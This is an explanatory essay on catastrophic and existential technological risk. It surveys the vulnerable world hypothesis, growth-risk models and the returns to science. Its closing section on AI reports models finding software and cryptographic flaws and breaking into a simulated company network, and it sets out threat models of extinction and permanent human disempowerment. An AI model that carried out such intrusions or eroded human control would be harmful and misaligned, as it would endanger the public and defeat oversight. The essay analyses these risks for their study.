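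"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. A black ball can therefore cause devastation without causing a pure catastrophe. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that an atomic bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but many cities would probably have been destroyed anyway. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched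 uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew that in advance, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky.

A black ball could also tempt governments to attack first. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because its submarines were almost impossible to find. If a new invention had made them easy to track, whichever side struck first might have expected to survive. Fear of being attacked first could then have started a war that neither side wanted.

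Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" are a narrower category. They are simple and cheap enough for an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources to follow, and they would do catastrophic damage to humanity. He mentions cheap antimatter bombs as an example. Present knowledge is a poor guide to whether such recipes exist. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

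The urn is a misleading model in some ways. The draws are neither random nor independent, and their dependence changes the long-run chance of ruin. Suppose there is an even chance that the urn contains no black balls, and that otherwise the risk of ruin is 0.2 percent a year. The risk in the first year is then 0.1 percent, as in the earlier calculation, but the chance of ruin within 1,000 years is 43 percent instead of 63 percent, and it never rises above 50 percent. Each century that passes without ruin makes it more likely that the urn contains no black balls.

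The danger of an invention also depends on what else exists when it arrives. Nielsen points out that long-range nuclear missiles would have been less threatening if an effective missile shield had come first. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, argues that faster progress could therefore be safer, because it gives people more chances to find an antidote in time. But even after an antidote was found, one person might use the weapon before the antidote had reached most of the world. Nielsen also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that no defence could stop. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would probably be never to develop the science that led to it.

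Attempts to avoid ruin can also risk causing it. Bostrom rejects a complete halt to technological development as unrealistic, and adds that a permanent halt would itself be an existential catastrophe. He argues that reliable protection against every kind of black ball would require intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance, but he acknowledges that both have serious dangers and does not claim that the case for them is settled. The economist Robin Hanson has warned that a strong world government could become a single point of failure. It could also become the permanent worldwide tyranny that people most want to avoid.

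Taleb and colleagues prefer removing or separating things to adding controls. They suggest barriers that stop a failure in one place from spreading, so that people can experiment and make mistakes locally. Some places would then stay unharmed even if nobody could predict the next disaster. Barriers would not help against a cause that crosses all of them, such as soot in the stratosphere, and people would lose some of the gains from trade and travel.

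### Whether a smaller catastrophe can cost the whole future

Disasters that leave survivors can also matter for humanity's long-term future, as Nick Beckstead argues in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He distinguishes "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which cause extinction. Level 1 events seem far more likely for nearly every danger he considers, with the possible exception of advanced AI. If civilisation might never fully recover from a level 1 event, the total threat of such events to the long-term future could be about as large as that of extinction.

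For example, suppose level 1 events are 100 times as likely as level 2 events. If 1 percent of level 1 events led to a permanent loss as bad as extinction, the two levels would threaten the future equally. If only 0.01 percent did, level 1 events would pose a hundredth of the threat that level 2 events do. Beckstead gives no precise probability but thinks recovery is much more likely than not.

He is doubtful because nobody fully understands what caused the scientific and social progress of recent centuries. He compares humanity to someone who knows almost nothing about trees and wants to be sure that a sapling will grow into a giant redwood even if it loses 40 percent of its branches. The sapling might recover, but its owner has little reason to be confident. The Black Death is a weak precedent because it struck before the period of rapid progress, and the world wars and the 1918 influenza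 are weak precedents because each killed a far smaller share of humanity.

A catastrophe might do lasting damage even if it didn't reach everyone. It might kill many of the scientists who pass on skills that are hard to learn from books, or destroy the institutions that support them. While progress stalled, people might use up the fossil fuels they would need to rebuild industry, or a second disaster might strike. GiveWell's post also describes how an authoritarian state could become dominant and later use advanced technology to make its power permanent.

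A level 1 event might instead make people more careful. Beckstead accepts this but expects people to learn only a narrow lesson, since the 1918 influenza encouraged them to prepare for pandemics but did little to make them prepare for nuclear war. Sören Mindermann, a commenter, replied that people might learn a broader lesson from a disaster caused by countries failing to cooperate. Beckstead doubted it, because devastating wars have had similar causes and have not made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

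Another commenter, Carl Shulman, agreed that the two levels may pose similar total risks but pointed out that extra effort could still do more good at one level than at the other. Governments already have strong reasons to prevent disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of their citizens, but they may give no extra weight to the possibility that a disaster kills everyone, so cheap ways to prevent that outcome could be going unused. Beckstead replied that level 1 events seemed about as neglected in practice, and gave the example of engineered pandemics, which received little attention at either level.

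## Whether protection grows as fast as danger

Technology also gives people better ways to detect disasters, defend against them and recover. If protection improves faster than danger grows, the worst event people are likely to see may become less severe even as the worst possible event becomes more severe. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because someone can accept all its premises and still expect the future to be safer.

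### Falling deaths from natural disasters

In the 1920s and 1930s, floods, droughts, storms and earthquakes killed roughly half a million people a year, according to Our World in Data's figures from the disaster database EM-DAT. In the 2010s they killed about 50,000 a year. The world's population more than tripled in between, so the average person's risk of dying in such a disaster fell by more than 95 percent.

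Bangladesh shows how this happened. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970. Cyclone Sidr, which was about as strong, killed about 3,400 in 2007. By then the country had storm shelters, better forecasts and thousands of volunteers who carried warnings from village to village. Bangladesh was still poor, so much of the improvement came from cheap measures. The storms that could strike the coast were no weaker than before, but the likely death toll had fallen about a hundredfold.

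The worldwide figures are not conclusive. A few disasters in China and the Soviet Union account for most of the deaths in the early decades, and when a few disasters can cause most of the deaths, the figures for recent decades may partly reflect luck. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed about 230,000 people, most of whom had no warning. Earthquakes also don't become more powerful as science advances, so any improvement in protection against them reduces the danger, while protection against engineered viruses has to improve faster than the viruses become more dangerous.

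### Wealth, knowledge and antidotes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought safety came mainly from prosperity. He noted in *Richer is Safer* (1980) that nearly every increase in industry and wealth between 1870 and 1970 went along with greater safety from accidents and disease. In an encyclopaedia entry on Econlib, he and his son Adam added that rich economies waste less. Communist countries used two to four times as much energy and material as capitalist ones to produce the same output, and were far more polluted.

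In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argued that people usually do better by learning to recover from harm than by trying to prevent it all in advance. Reason's review of the book, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, explains his reasoning that when many people in a free society take small risks, some get hurt and everyone else learns what to avoid. A central authority that forbids those risks also prevents this learning. But Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. This concession is important here because nobody would survive a total catastrophe to learn from it.

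In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues more generally that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they know how, so every avoidable disaster results from a lack of knowledge. On this view, slowing the growth of knowledge is itself dangerous, because nobody can tell which discovery the next emergency will require. The argument gives a reason to think that defences are possible, but it does not show that people will find them in time.

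*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that faster progress shortens the time between a dangerous technology and its antidote. Suppose the technology is due in 10 years and the antidote in 30. If all research goes twice as fast, they arrive in 5 years and 15, and people are exposed for 10 years instead of 20. A threat may also have several antidotes. Strict control of laboratories could stop bioterrorism, but so could cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems. The essay assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote and that a fully developed civilisation would be stable, but these assumptions are close to the points in dispute.

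### Survival when risk keeps falling

A constant risk of ruin makes ruin almost certain in the long run, but a falling risk may not. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 1 percent in the first century and halves every century after that. The risks for all future centuries then add up to 2 percent, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is about e^(−0.02), or 98 percent.

The chance of surviving indefinitely depends on the starting risk and how fast it falls. If the first century's risk is 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the chance drops to 81 percent. If the risk starts at 1 percent but halves only once every ten centuries, the chance is 86 percent.

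The risk can also fall too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If it is 1 percent in the first century, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain eventually. But it could take a very long time, since the chance of surviving the first 1,000 centuries would be about 93 percent.

### A model of growth and risk

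In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give a reason why faster technological progress might lower the risk of catastrophe. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Civilisation passes through each level once, so moving twice as fast halves the time it spends at each level and the risk it faces there. If technology stops advancing at a level that carries any risk, catastrophe is eventually certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

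This model doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk, for instance by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they actually consume. The constant k sets the overall level of risk. In the worked example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people consume the same amount as before, x halves and the risk falls by half.

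At first the yearly risk rises and the planner does nothing about it, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. As they grow richer, they value an extra dollar less and their lives and futures more. At some point the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the yearly risk begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

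Faster growth brings the turning point closer. It can also make people more careful even before they get richer, because they have a better future to lose. These effects don't require unusual concern for distant generations, since the planner in the example discounts the future by 2 percent a year.

The example starts in 1949, and its yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and peaks around 2049. The chance of surviving indefinitely from now on is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points, because the jump skips only ten years of risk. Most of the danger comes after the peak, because in the long run the risk falls by just 0.4 percent a year and takes more than 170 years to halve.

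A century after the turning point, people in the example would also be giving up about 70 percent of what they could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and efforts to prevent smaller disasters. But even a figure a thousand times higher would be only a tenth of 1 percent of output.

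### What the model assumes

Two conditions decide whether survival is possible in the model. Safety measures have to be effective enough for people to reduce the risk without cutting their consumption below its old level, which is why β must be larger than α. The value of extra consumption also has to fall fast enough as people get richer. In the example, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to about 35 percent of what it was. If doubling consumption cut that value by half or less, people would never give up enough for the total risk to stay finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic research that supports a fast enough fall, but it concerns ordinary choices, not the survival of humanity.

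The result also depends on everything that affects risk speeding up, including safety. In a counterexample, safety improves on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to the rest of technology. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 14 percent with one kind of slow technological growth, and zero with faster growth.

Some dangers come from inventing something rather than from living with the invention. If ten experiments each have a 1 percent chance of destroying the world, the total risk is about 10 percent whether they take ten years or a hundred. Going faster doesn't lower that risk, and raises it if running several experiments at once makes each more dangerous. Only stopping before the last experiment would reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth has an ambiguous effect on this kind of risk.

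The assumption of a single sensible planner is the hardest to defend. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of early work on the model, objected that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* also mentions that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift to safety. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the present danger is temporary. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of his paper, he is not convinced by either the Kuznets curve or the hope that human wisdom will catch up with human power.

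Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology reduces the total risk only if policy fails badly and for a long time. Such failures are plausible, since governments have kept large nuclear arsenals for decades. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stagnation, but it doesn't imply that faster growth is always safer.

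### Whether faster science is worth its dangers

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, tried to quantify the benefits and dangers of faster science. He compared a world where science continues as usual with one where it pauses for a year. The pause somewhat lowers people's income and worsens their health, but it also delays by a year the point when small groups can engineer deadly viruses.

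He estimated that a year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25 percent and accounts for a little over half of a normal year's gain in life expectancy. These benefits take 74 years to reach the average person. Discoveries take about 20 years to become technologies in rich countries, and the technologies take another 54 to spread around the world. Engineered viruses could spread in weeks or months. He assumed that the dangerous period would begin in about 15 years.

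Clancy estimated the size of the danger from a forecasting tournament in which up to 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated with specialists, including 14 in biosecurity. The table shows what he inferred from their median forecasts. It gives the value of a dollar spent on science as a multiple of the value of giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

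| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death in the dangerous period | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Value of a dollar of science, leaving out extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| How valuable the long-run future must be for faster science to do net harm | 19,000 to 91,000 years of present welfare | 95 to 470 years of present welfare |

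With no new danger, the value of a dollar of science would be 69, so the superforecasters' figures hardly change it. Science is well worth its cost even on the experts' figure, which amounts to an average of about 3 million extra deaths a year. Apart from extinction, faster science does net harm only if the extra yearly risk of death exceeds about 0.13 to 0.15 percent. That is 10 to 12 million deaths a year, roughly the worldwide toll of Covid-19 in 2021.

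The risk of extinction can make faster science harmful overall. The last row measures the value of everything after the world has changed too much for past trends to apply, in units of one year of welfare for everyone alive today. If the experts are right, faster science does net harm once that future is worth a few centuries of present welfare, and many people would value it at far more. If the superforecasters are right, the future would have to be worth tens of thousands of years of present welfare before faster science did net harm.

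Clancy trusts the superforecasters more than the experts. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to expect less extinction risk. In an earlier exercise, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but there was apparently only one. He puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6 percent. He gets this by multiplying a one-in-four chance that the experts are right, an even chance that new science still affects when the danger arrives, and an even chance that science can't get people to safety sooner.

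He acknowledges that the losses in those 6 percent of cases could outweigh the gains in the rest, but declines to do the full calculation because he distrusts models so far from experience. A rough calculation can use 6 percent of the experts' extinction risk, which is still about nine times the superforecasters' figure. At that risk, his more realistic model of health implies that faster science would do net harm if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare, ignoring any chance that faster science lowers the risk. His study therefore makes a strong case that science is worth its ordinary dangers, but a much weaker case that it is worth the risk of total loss.

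### When defence falls behind

Clancy also gives evidence that science responds quickly to new threats. About 5 percent of new academic papers after May 2020 were related to Covid-19, and companies and universities started more clinical trials than would normally be expected for a disease with its potential death toll. Both groups in the tournament expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050. The experts' figures imply a fall from 0.41 percent to 0.13 percent, if no other upheaval comes first.

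A fast response can still be too late. Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain approved a fully tested vaccine that December. No earlier vaccine against a new disease had been developed so quickly, but by then the virus had reached nearly every country and killed about 1.5 million people by official counts. A deadlier virus could have killed far more people in those eleven months.

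Defence also has to succeed every time if a single failure is enough for a global catastrophe. If one group a year attempts such an attack and defences stop nine attempts in ten, the yearly risk is 10 percent. If defences improve until they stop 99 in 100, but cheaper technology raises the number of attempts to 20 a year, the yearly risk rises to about 18 percent. The risk rises because the number of attempts has grown twentyfold, while the share that get through has fallen only tenfold.

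### Fragile worlds and useful links

Civilisation might become easier to break even if nobody invents a worse weapon. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that some kinds of complexity make societies fragile, and that growing fragility may be inevitable as technology advances. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* gives a strong form of the hypothesis, in which continued development eventually makes a shock large enough to cause complete collapse almost certain. Manheim treats a fragile world as a type of Bostrom's vulnerable world, but one where the danger comes from the way ordinary systems depend on one another rather than from a black ball.

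Competition may keep protection from growing as fast as danger. A company that keeps no spare parts or backup suppliers saves money every year, while the cost of a rare breakdown falls mostly on other people. If every company does the same, a shortage in one place can stop production in many others.

Protective technology can itself cause many systems to fail at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that guards computers against attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. The company withdrew it within about an hour and a half. Instructions for fixing the fault spread over the same network as the update, and most of the affected machines were working again within days.

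Links between countries also carry aid, knowledge and spare capacity. Suppose ten regions each grow 20 percent more food than they eat, and each has a one-in-ten chance every year of losing half its harvest. A region on its own goes hungry in one year out of ten. If the regions share their food and their harvests fail independently, they run short only when at least four harvests fail in the same year, which happens in about one year out of 80, and with four failures each region is only 4 percent short.

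The same links don't help if all ten harvests fail at once. They can also fail when people need them most, if governments ban exports to protect their own citizens. Connection makes local disasters much less deadly, but its effect on the worst disasters depends on whether it spreads help more effectively than harm. Stores of food and equipment in each region would let people keep the benefits of trade without relying on it entirely. The hypothesis is right that competition tends to remove such reserves, but governments can require them or pay for them, so growing fragility is not inevitable.

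### Developing protective technologies first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. If a dangerous technology arrives ten years before its defence, and each year in between carries a 1 percent risk of a global catastrophe, the total risk is about 10 percent. Developing the defence five years sooner, or the dangerous technology five years later, would cut the risk to about 5 percent. Doubling the speed of all research would do the same but would be much harder. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more for safety than changing the speed of research in general.

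It is hard to know which technologies protect people. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of a missile shield. A country with one might be more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Submarines that can retaliate after a nuclear attack serve mainly to deter such an attack, though they look offensive. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who plans to release the disease. Nielsen thinks vaccines, fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft are clearly protective on balance, but finds it much harder to judge technologies whose effects lie decades ahead.

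Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. Bostrom's original list of technologies worth pursuing included surveillance and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and suspects that few people today would include work on superintelligence. He recommends that people with different views regularly reassess which technologies are protective, and suggests that prediction markets might help.

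Bostrom was sceptical of bans because a single breach could be fatal, but Nielsen thinks imperfect bans are worth considering. A lock on a house is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* warns that a ban may mostly stop people who would have used the technology harmlessly. If governments banned a cheaper, laser-based way to enrich uranium, companies that make fuel for power stations would obey, but a state that wanted a bomb would not.

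Current proposals to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria while allowing work on separate mirror molecules follow Bostrom's approach. Government policy has been less consistent. In May 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful until officials had written a new policy. That August the US health department began to wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. It said it would put the money into vaccines with a better safety record and broader protection, but many scientists consider mRNA the fastest way to make a vaccine against a new virus.

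## What the argument implies for advanced AI

The most capable AI systems of December 2026 can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century and break into a hardened computer network without human help. They fit the first two premises of the argument unusually well, because one model can affect people everywhere and much of what makes it useful also makes it dangerous. It is far less certain that AI could harm everyone severely, which a total catastrophe would require.

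### Where AI's reach comes from

Training a leading model takes months and thousands of specialised chips, but its owner can then copy the resulting file in hours. A human expert takes decades to train and cannot be copied. The smallpox campaign had to send trained people to each outbreak, whereas a company can put the same model to work in every country on the same day. The supply of chips and electricity limits how many copies can run at once.

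Many people and organisations use the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. Those institutions would then resemble the 100 linked regions, which look safe in most years but all fail in the same year. A developer can correct a flaw for everyone who uses a model on the developer's computers, but not in copies that other people have downloaded.

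AI also weakens the limit that slow human reactions and habits place on how fast things happen, which von Neumann took for granted. An AI system that acts without waiting for a person can do more and finish sooner, which leaves people less time to notice a mistake and stop it.

### A century of progress in a decade

AI may matter most through the other technologies it helps people invent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They note that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms have also cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and improvements made after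 the main training add roughly another factor of three. These gains multiply to more than thirtyfold a year.

With growth that fast, AI would soon do far more research than humans. Suppose AI does 1 percent of the world's research and its output grows tenfold a year, while human output grows by 5 percent. AI would do nearly as much research as humans after two years and about 80 times as much after four.

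MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times faster to show what such a decade might be like. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

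If events happened ten times as fast, history could take a different course, because people can't think ten times as fast. It would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, including thought, only the dates would change. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

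MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that faster progress could bring much longer healthy lives and enormous wealth, along with new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships that AI makes hard to overthrow. They do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall, but they argue that people would face many irreversible decisions in quick succession, with no time for trial and error.

They also expect the acceleration to be uneven. Research that relies on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, would speed up most, and research that needs slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up least. Protective technology could therefore fall behind dangerous technology. For example, if AI shortened the design of a pathogen more than the testing of a vaccine, people would be exposed for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample,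 in which safety improves on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates, would then be closer to reality than their main model.

The objection to the whole forecast is that more research effort does not necessarily produce more progress. A thousand times as many researchers would not make a cell divide faster or a clinical trial shorter. Nielsen expects AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks but thinks new ones will appear. The forecast is most believable for mathematics, where AI needs no laboratory.

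### Proofs and codes

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

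Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, without an ordinary paper to explain it. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted the proof, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. Williams said it was stronger than a solution that OpenAI had released in September. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem were among the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each.

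Anyone can use both results, and they will stay true. They also came suddenly, whereas vaccines and fertiliser spread slowly. But their effect on ordinary life may be small for some time. Engineers already design aircraft using approximate solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, and neither result has yet brought a benefit comparable to feeding billions of people. The Riemann proof is better evidence that AI can make extreme discoveries than that it has already produced extreme benefits.

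Mathematical skill can also break cryptography, which keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed, though years of safe use had given no sign of them. Computers around the world share a small number of cryptographic methods, so a weakness in one method exposes every system that uses it to the same failure.

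The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the danger. The secrecy may not last, because two companies made such discoveries independently and, as they point out, laboratories outside the US are also doing research.

In this case, the protection existed before the danger, partly by luck. Cryptographers had already developed "post-quantum" standards to resist future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, so the newly found weaknesses do not affect them. But a standard protects only the systems that have adopted it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but have moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027.

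They defend the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion. The argument is still strong when people can fix a weakness by switching to something that already exists, but it would be much weaker for a discovery with no known defence.

### The PHP flaws

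The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on almost any server that uses PHP. The security firm Calif had found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Some weeks later Wiz, a security team at Google, independently found both flaws using the same model and one of Google's own.

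Shared models may therefore make discoveries, as well as failures, happen at the same time. If two teams of defenders can find the same flaw within weeks of each other, attackers may find it soon after. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies also saw early attempts.

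European and British cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites went offline before the fix was ready. When it was released, some operators first had to find out whether they used PHP. A month later, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that an October patch had not fully fixed (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

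OpenAI presented the episode as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do, and has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity programme for defenders who lack resources. Calif was more cautious. It had used only generally available models, and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Each company's view suits its own business. Calif's account is reassuring about what AI can do alone, but skilled attackers can also learn PHP's history and could make a similar discovery.

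### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) indicates how quickly AI has improved at cyberattacks. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

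OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped find the PHP flaws, failed every time. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 per run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts.

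The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that the public version has, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. All the runs also targeted the same network. Even for that network, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent.

The result also makes danger harder to measure. Once a model succeeds every time, the test can no longer show how much stronger the next model is, and the institute needs months to build a replacement. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

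### More known flaws, but few attacks

The share of software flaws that attackers exploit has not grown so far, though one might expect it to if AI mainly helped attackers. By 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 in another count. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI, yet the share exploited has stayed near 1.4 percent, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). For flaws found with AI, the share was about 1 percent in July, according to Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026).

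A rise in published flaws is partly good news, because most of the flaws already existed and the software's owners can now fix them. But if attackers exploit a steady share of published flaws, a larger total still means more attacks. At 1.4 percent, the number of exploited flaws would have risen from about 670 to about 1,400.

Other counts show smaller increases. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, found that published flaws rose by 105 percent in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 percent (Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*), so the monthly rate rose by about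 two-thirds. Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers making faster use of serious flaws that are already public. Publishing a flaw helps the people who need to fix it, but it also helps attackers who exploit it before it is fixed.

The Talos researchers expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, the present may be the most dangerous period, and software may be safer afterward. This depends on people fixing flaws faster than they write new ones, and on new code being no worse than the old.

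These counts don't measure severity, since they give the same weight to a flaw in PHP as to one in a program that a hundred people use. They are good evidence that AI has not already made cyberattacks overwhelming. But a single flaw in something that everyone depends on could do more harm than all the others combined, and it would barely change the share of flaws that are exploited.

### From wide harm to a pure catastrophe

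If most of the world's websites failed, nearly every country would be affected, but it would not be a pure catastrophe, because people would still have farms, doctors and the means to repair the computers. An attack that also stopped electricity or payments for months could kill many people, but some places would probably recover and help others. The harm would become total only if it lasted longer or affected something people cannot live without.

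Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish disruption, however severe, from three permanent outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, even if people survive. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. They might still be alive and prosperous, so disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe without being a pure one.

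A complete route to one of these outcomes has several stages. AI does something hazardous, which has serious effects. The effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, and civilisation as a whole suffers a catastrophe. Finally, humanity does not survive or civilisation does not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each stage needs its own evidence. An AI's success at an intellectual task, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, is weak evidence that the later stages could happen.

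The cases from late 2026 support only the early stages, because neither intervention nor recovery failed in either case. AI found serious flaws, some of which affected systems worldwide, but PHP's developers fixed the flaws in PHP, and replacements for the weak cryptography already exist.

Human extinction needs further explanation because people live in so many places and circumstances. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster. If governments and companies handed more and more decisions to AI, people might gradually lose the knowledge and authority to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating decisions is not disempowerment as long as people can still replace the systems and reverse the arrangement.

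A long chain of stages can make catastrophe look less likely than it is. Suppose six barriers stand between an accident and extinction, and each fails half the time. If they fail independently, all six fail in one case in 64. Now suppose that in a tenth of cases a shared weakness makes each barrier fail 90 percent of the time, and that in the other cases each fails about 46 percent of the time. Each barrier still fails half the time overall, but all six now fail in about one case in 16. Using the same AI model to run power stations, watch for attacks and plan the repairs would create such a shared weakness.

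Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction. They describe the balance between danger and control as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

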